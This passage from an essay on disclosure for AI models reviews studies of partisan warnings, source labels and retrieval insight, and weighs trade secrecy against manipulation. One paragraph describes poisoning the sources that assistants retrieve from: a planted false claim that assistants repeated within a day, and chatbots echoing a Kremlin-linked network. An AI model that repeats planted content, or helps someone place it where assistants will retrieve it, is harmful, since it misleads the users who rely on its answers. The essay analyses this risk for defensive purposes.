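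The milder partisan warning resembles a description of a corpus. Republicans read about material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read about material from cable news, X and conservative websites. But everyone talked to the same model, so the warnings' effect didn't depend on which way the model actually leaned. The warnings also made people more resistant to a correction that most economists would endorse. People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more.

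A useful disclosure would make readers doubt slanted answers more than balanced ones. The experiment couldn't show whether the warnings did this, because it didn't compare the two. It did show that describing a source's politics can reduce an assistant's influence even when the assistant is right.

### Source labels and insight into retrieval

Warren and colleagues tested source labels with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people also saw icons for the chatbot's sources, others saw an indication of its confidence, and a control group saw only the answer.

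The participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers 3.63. Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, but no two designs differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but that difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

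The icons appeared under both right and wrong answers, and people couldn't open them because they were shown in a screenshot. The experiment therefore measured how people react to seeing sources, not what they learn by reading them. In interviews for the same project, one person said a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research". Someone who reasons like this might trust an answer more because it has links, without opening any.

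Sources can help people who read them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones. They also cite findings that people often ignore links and engage more with evidence shown in the chat. Their interviewees likewise preferred extracts from the source to bare links. In their survey of 1,000 users, only 14 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did.

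Seeing how retrieval works may make people more cautious without changing how much they trust it. In the bachelor's thesis *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, Koghee (2026) had ten law students adjust a retriever's settings to try to bring the right passage of a human rights judgment to the top of the results. In one demonstration, no setting worked. The students' average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.47 to 3.50 out of 5. Their trust rose only from 2.20 to 2.37, which could easily be chance. Nine of the ten said the exercise had made them more cautious.

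The thesis studied ten students and had no control group, so its results can only suggest what a larger study might find. One of the three questions about understanding also changed between the two interviews. The students searched a single judgment, so they learned that a retriever can miss the right passage but not that someone may have left the right document out of the corpus.

### Secrecy, manipulation and readers who don't look

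Publishing exact ranking formulas could give away trade secrets, as companies may object, but the general explanations Mart proposes would mostly avoid this problem. Naming the collections, their dates and their known gaps would reveal little to a competitor, and an auditor can inspect logs under a duty of confidentiality. Private material needs more care. Sidley notes that a company's retrieved documents may contain trade secrets, and a law firm could hardly publish a list of its clients' memos, though it could tell its own lawyers that the assistant searches them.

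Manipulation is a more serious worry, because propagandists could use a published list of favored sites to decide where to place their material. Iceland's news site Vísir would be an easy choice for such a list, since 61% of the public considers it politically independent. But it publishes opinion pieces by members of the public, and every Vísir article the reviewers called untrustworthy was one of these. Anyone who knew an assistant favored the whole site could try to submit an opinion piece there.

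Secrecy gives only limited protection, though. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page, which AI assistants repeated within a day. They also cite a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the responses tested. Follow-up research attributed citations of the network mainly to niche questions with little reliable coverage. Disclosing those gaps could help someone fill them, but it would also show propagandists where to publish.

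An operator could instead limit the assistant to an approved list of sources. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of this because it gives whoever maintains the list a lot of editorial power, which is uncomfortable for a public body. Letting users choose the sites would avoid that, but a person with a legal problem may not know which ones to choose.

Many users will ignore what a company publishes, so the disclosure has to suit the person who will use it. A tenant in a cold flat is unlikely to read a description of the corpus and would probably benefit most from a line at the top of the answer, such as "This answer uses only legislation. For what to do first, see Citizens Advice." A council choosing an assistant for its tenants should read the description, and an auditor can make sense of logs that would mean little to the tenant or the council.

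No one appears to have tested a line like that. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies they discuss, including source labels and user-chosen sites, are "argued rather than tested". A trial could give tenants the same answer based on legislation, include the line for only half of them, and count how many in each group then wrote to their landlord.
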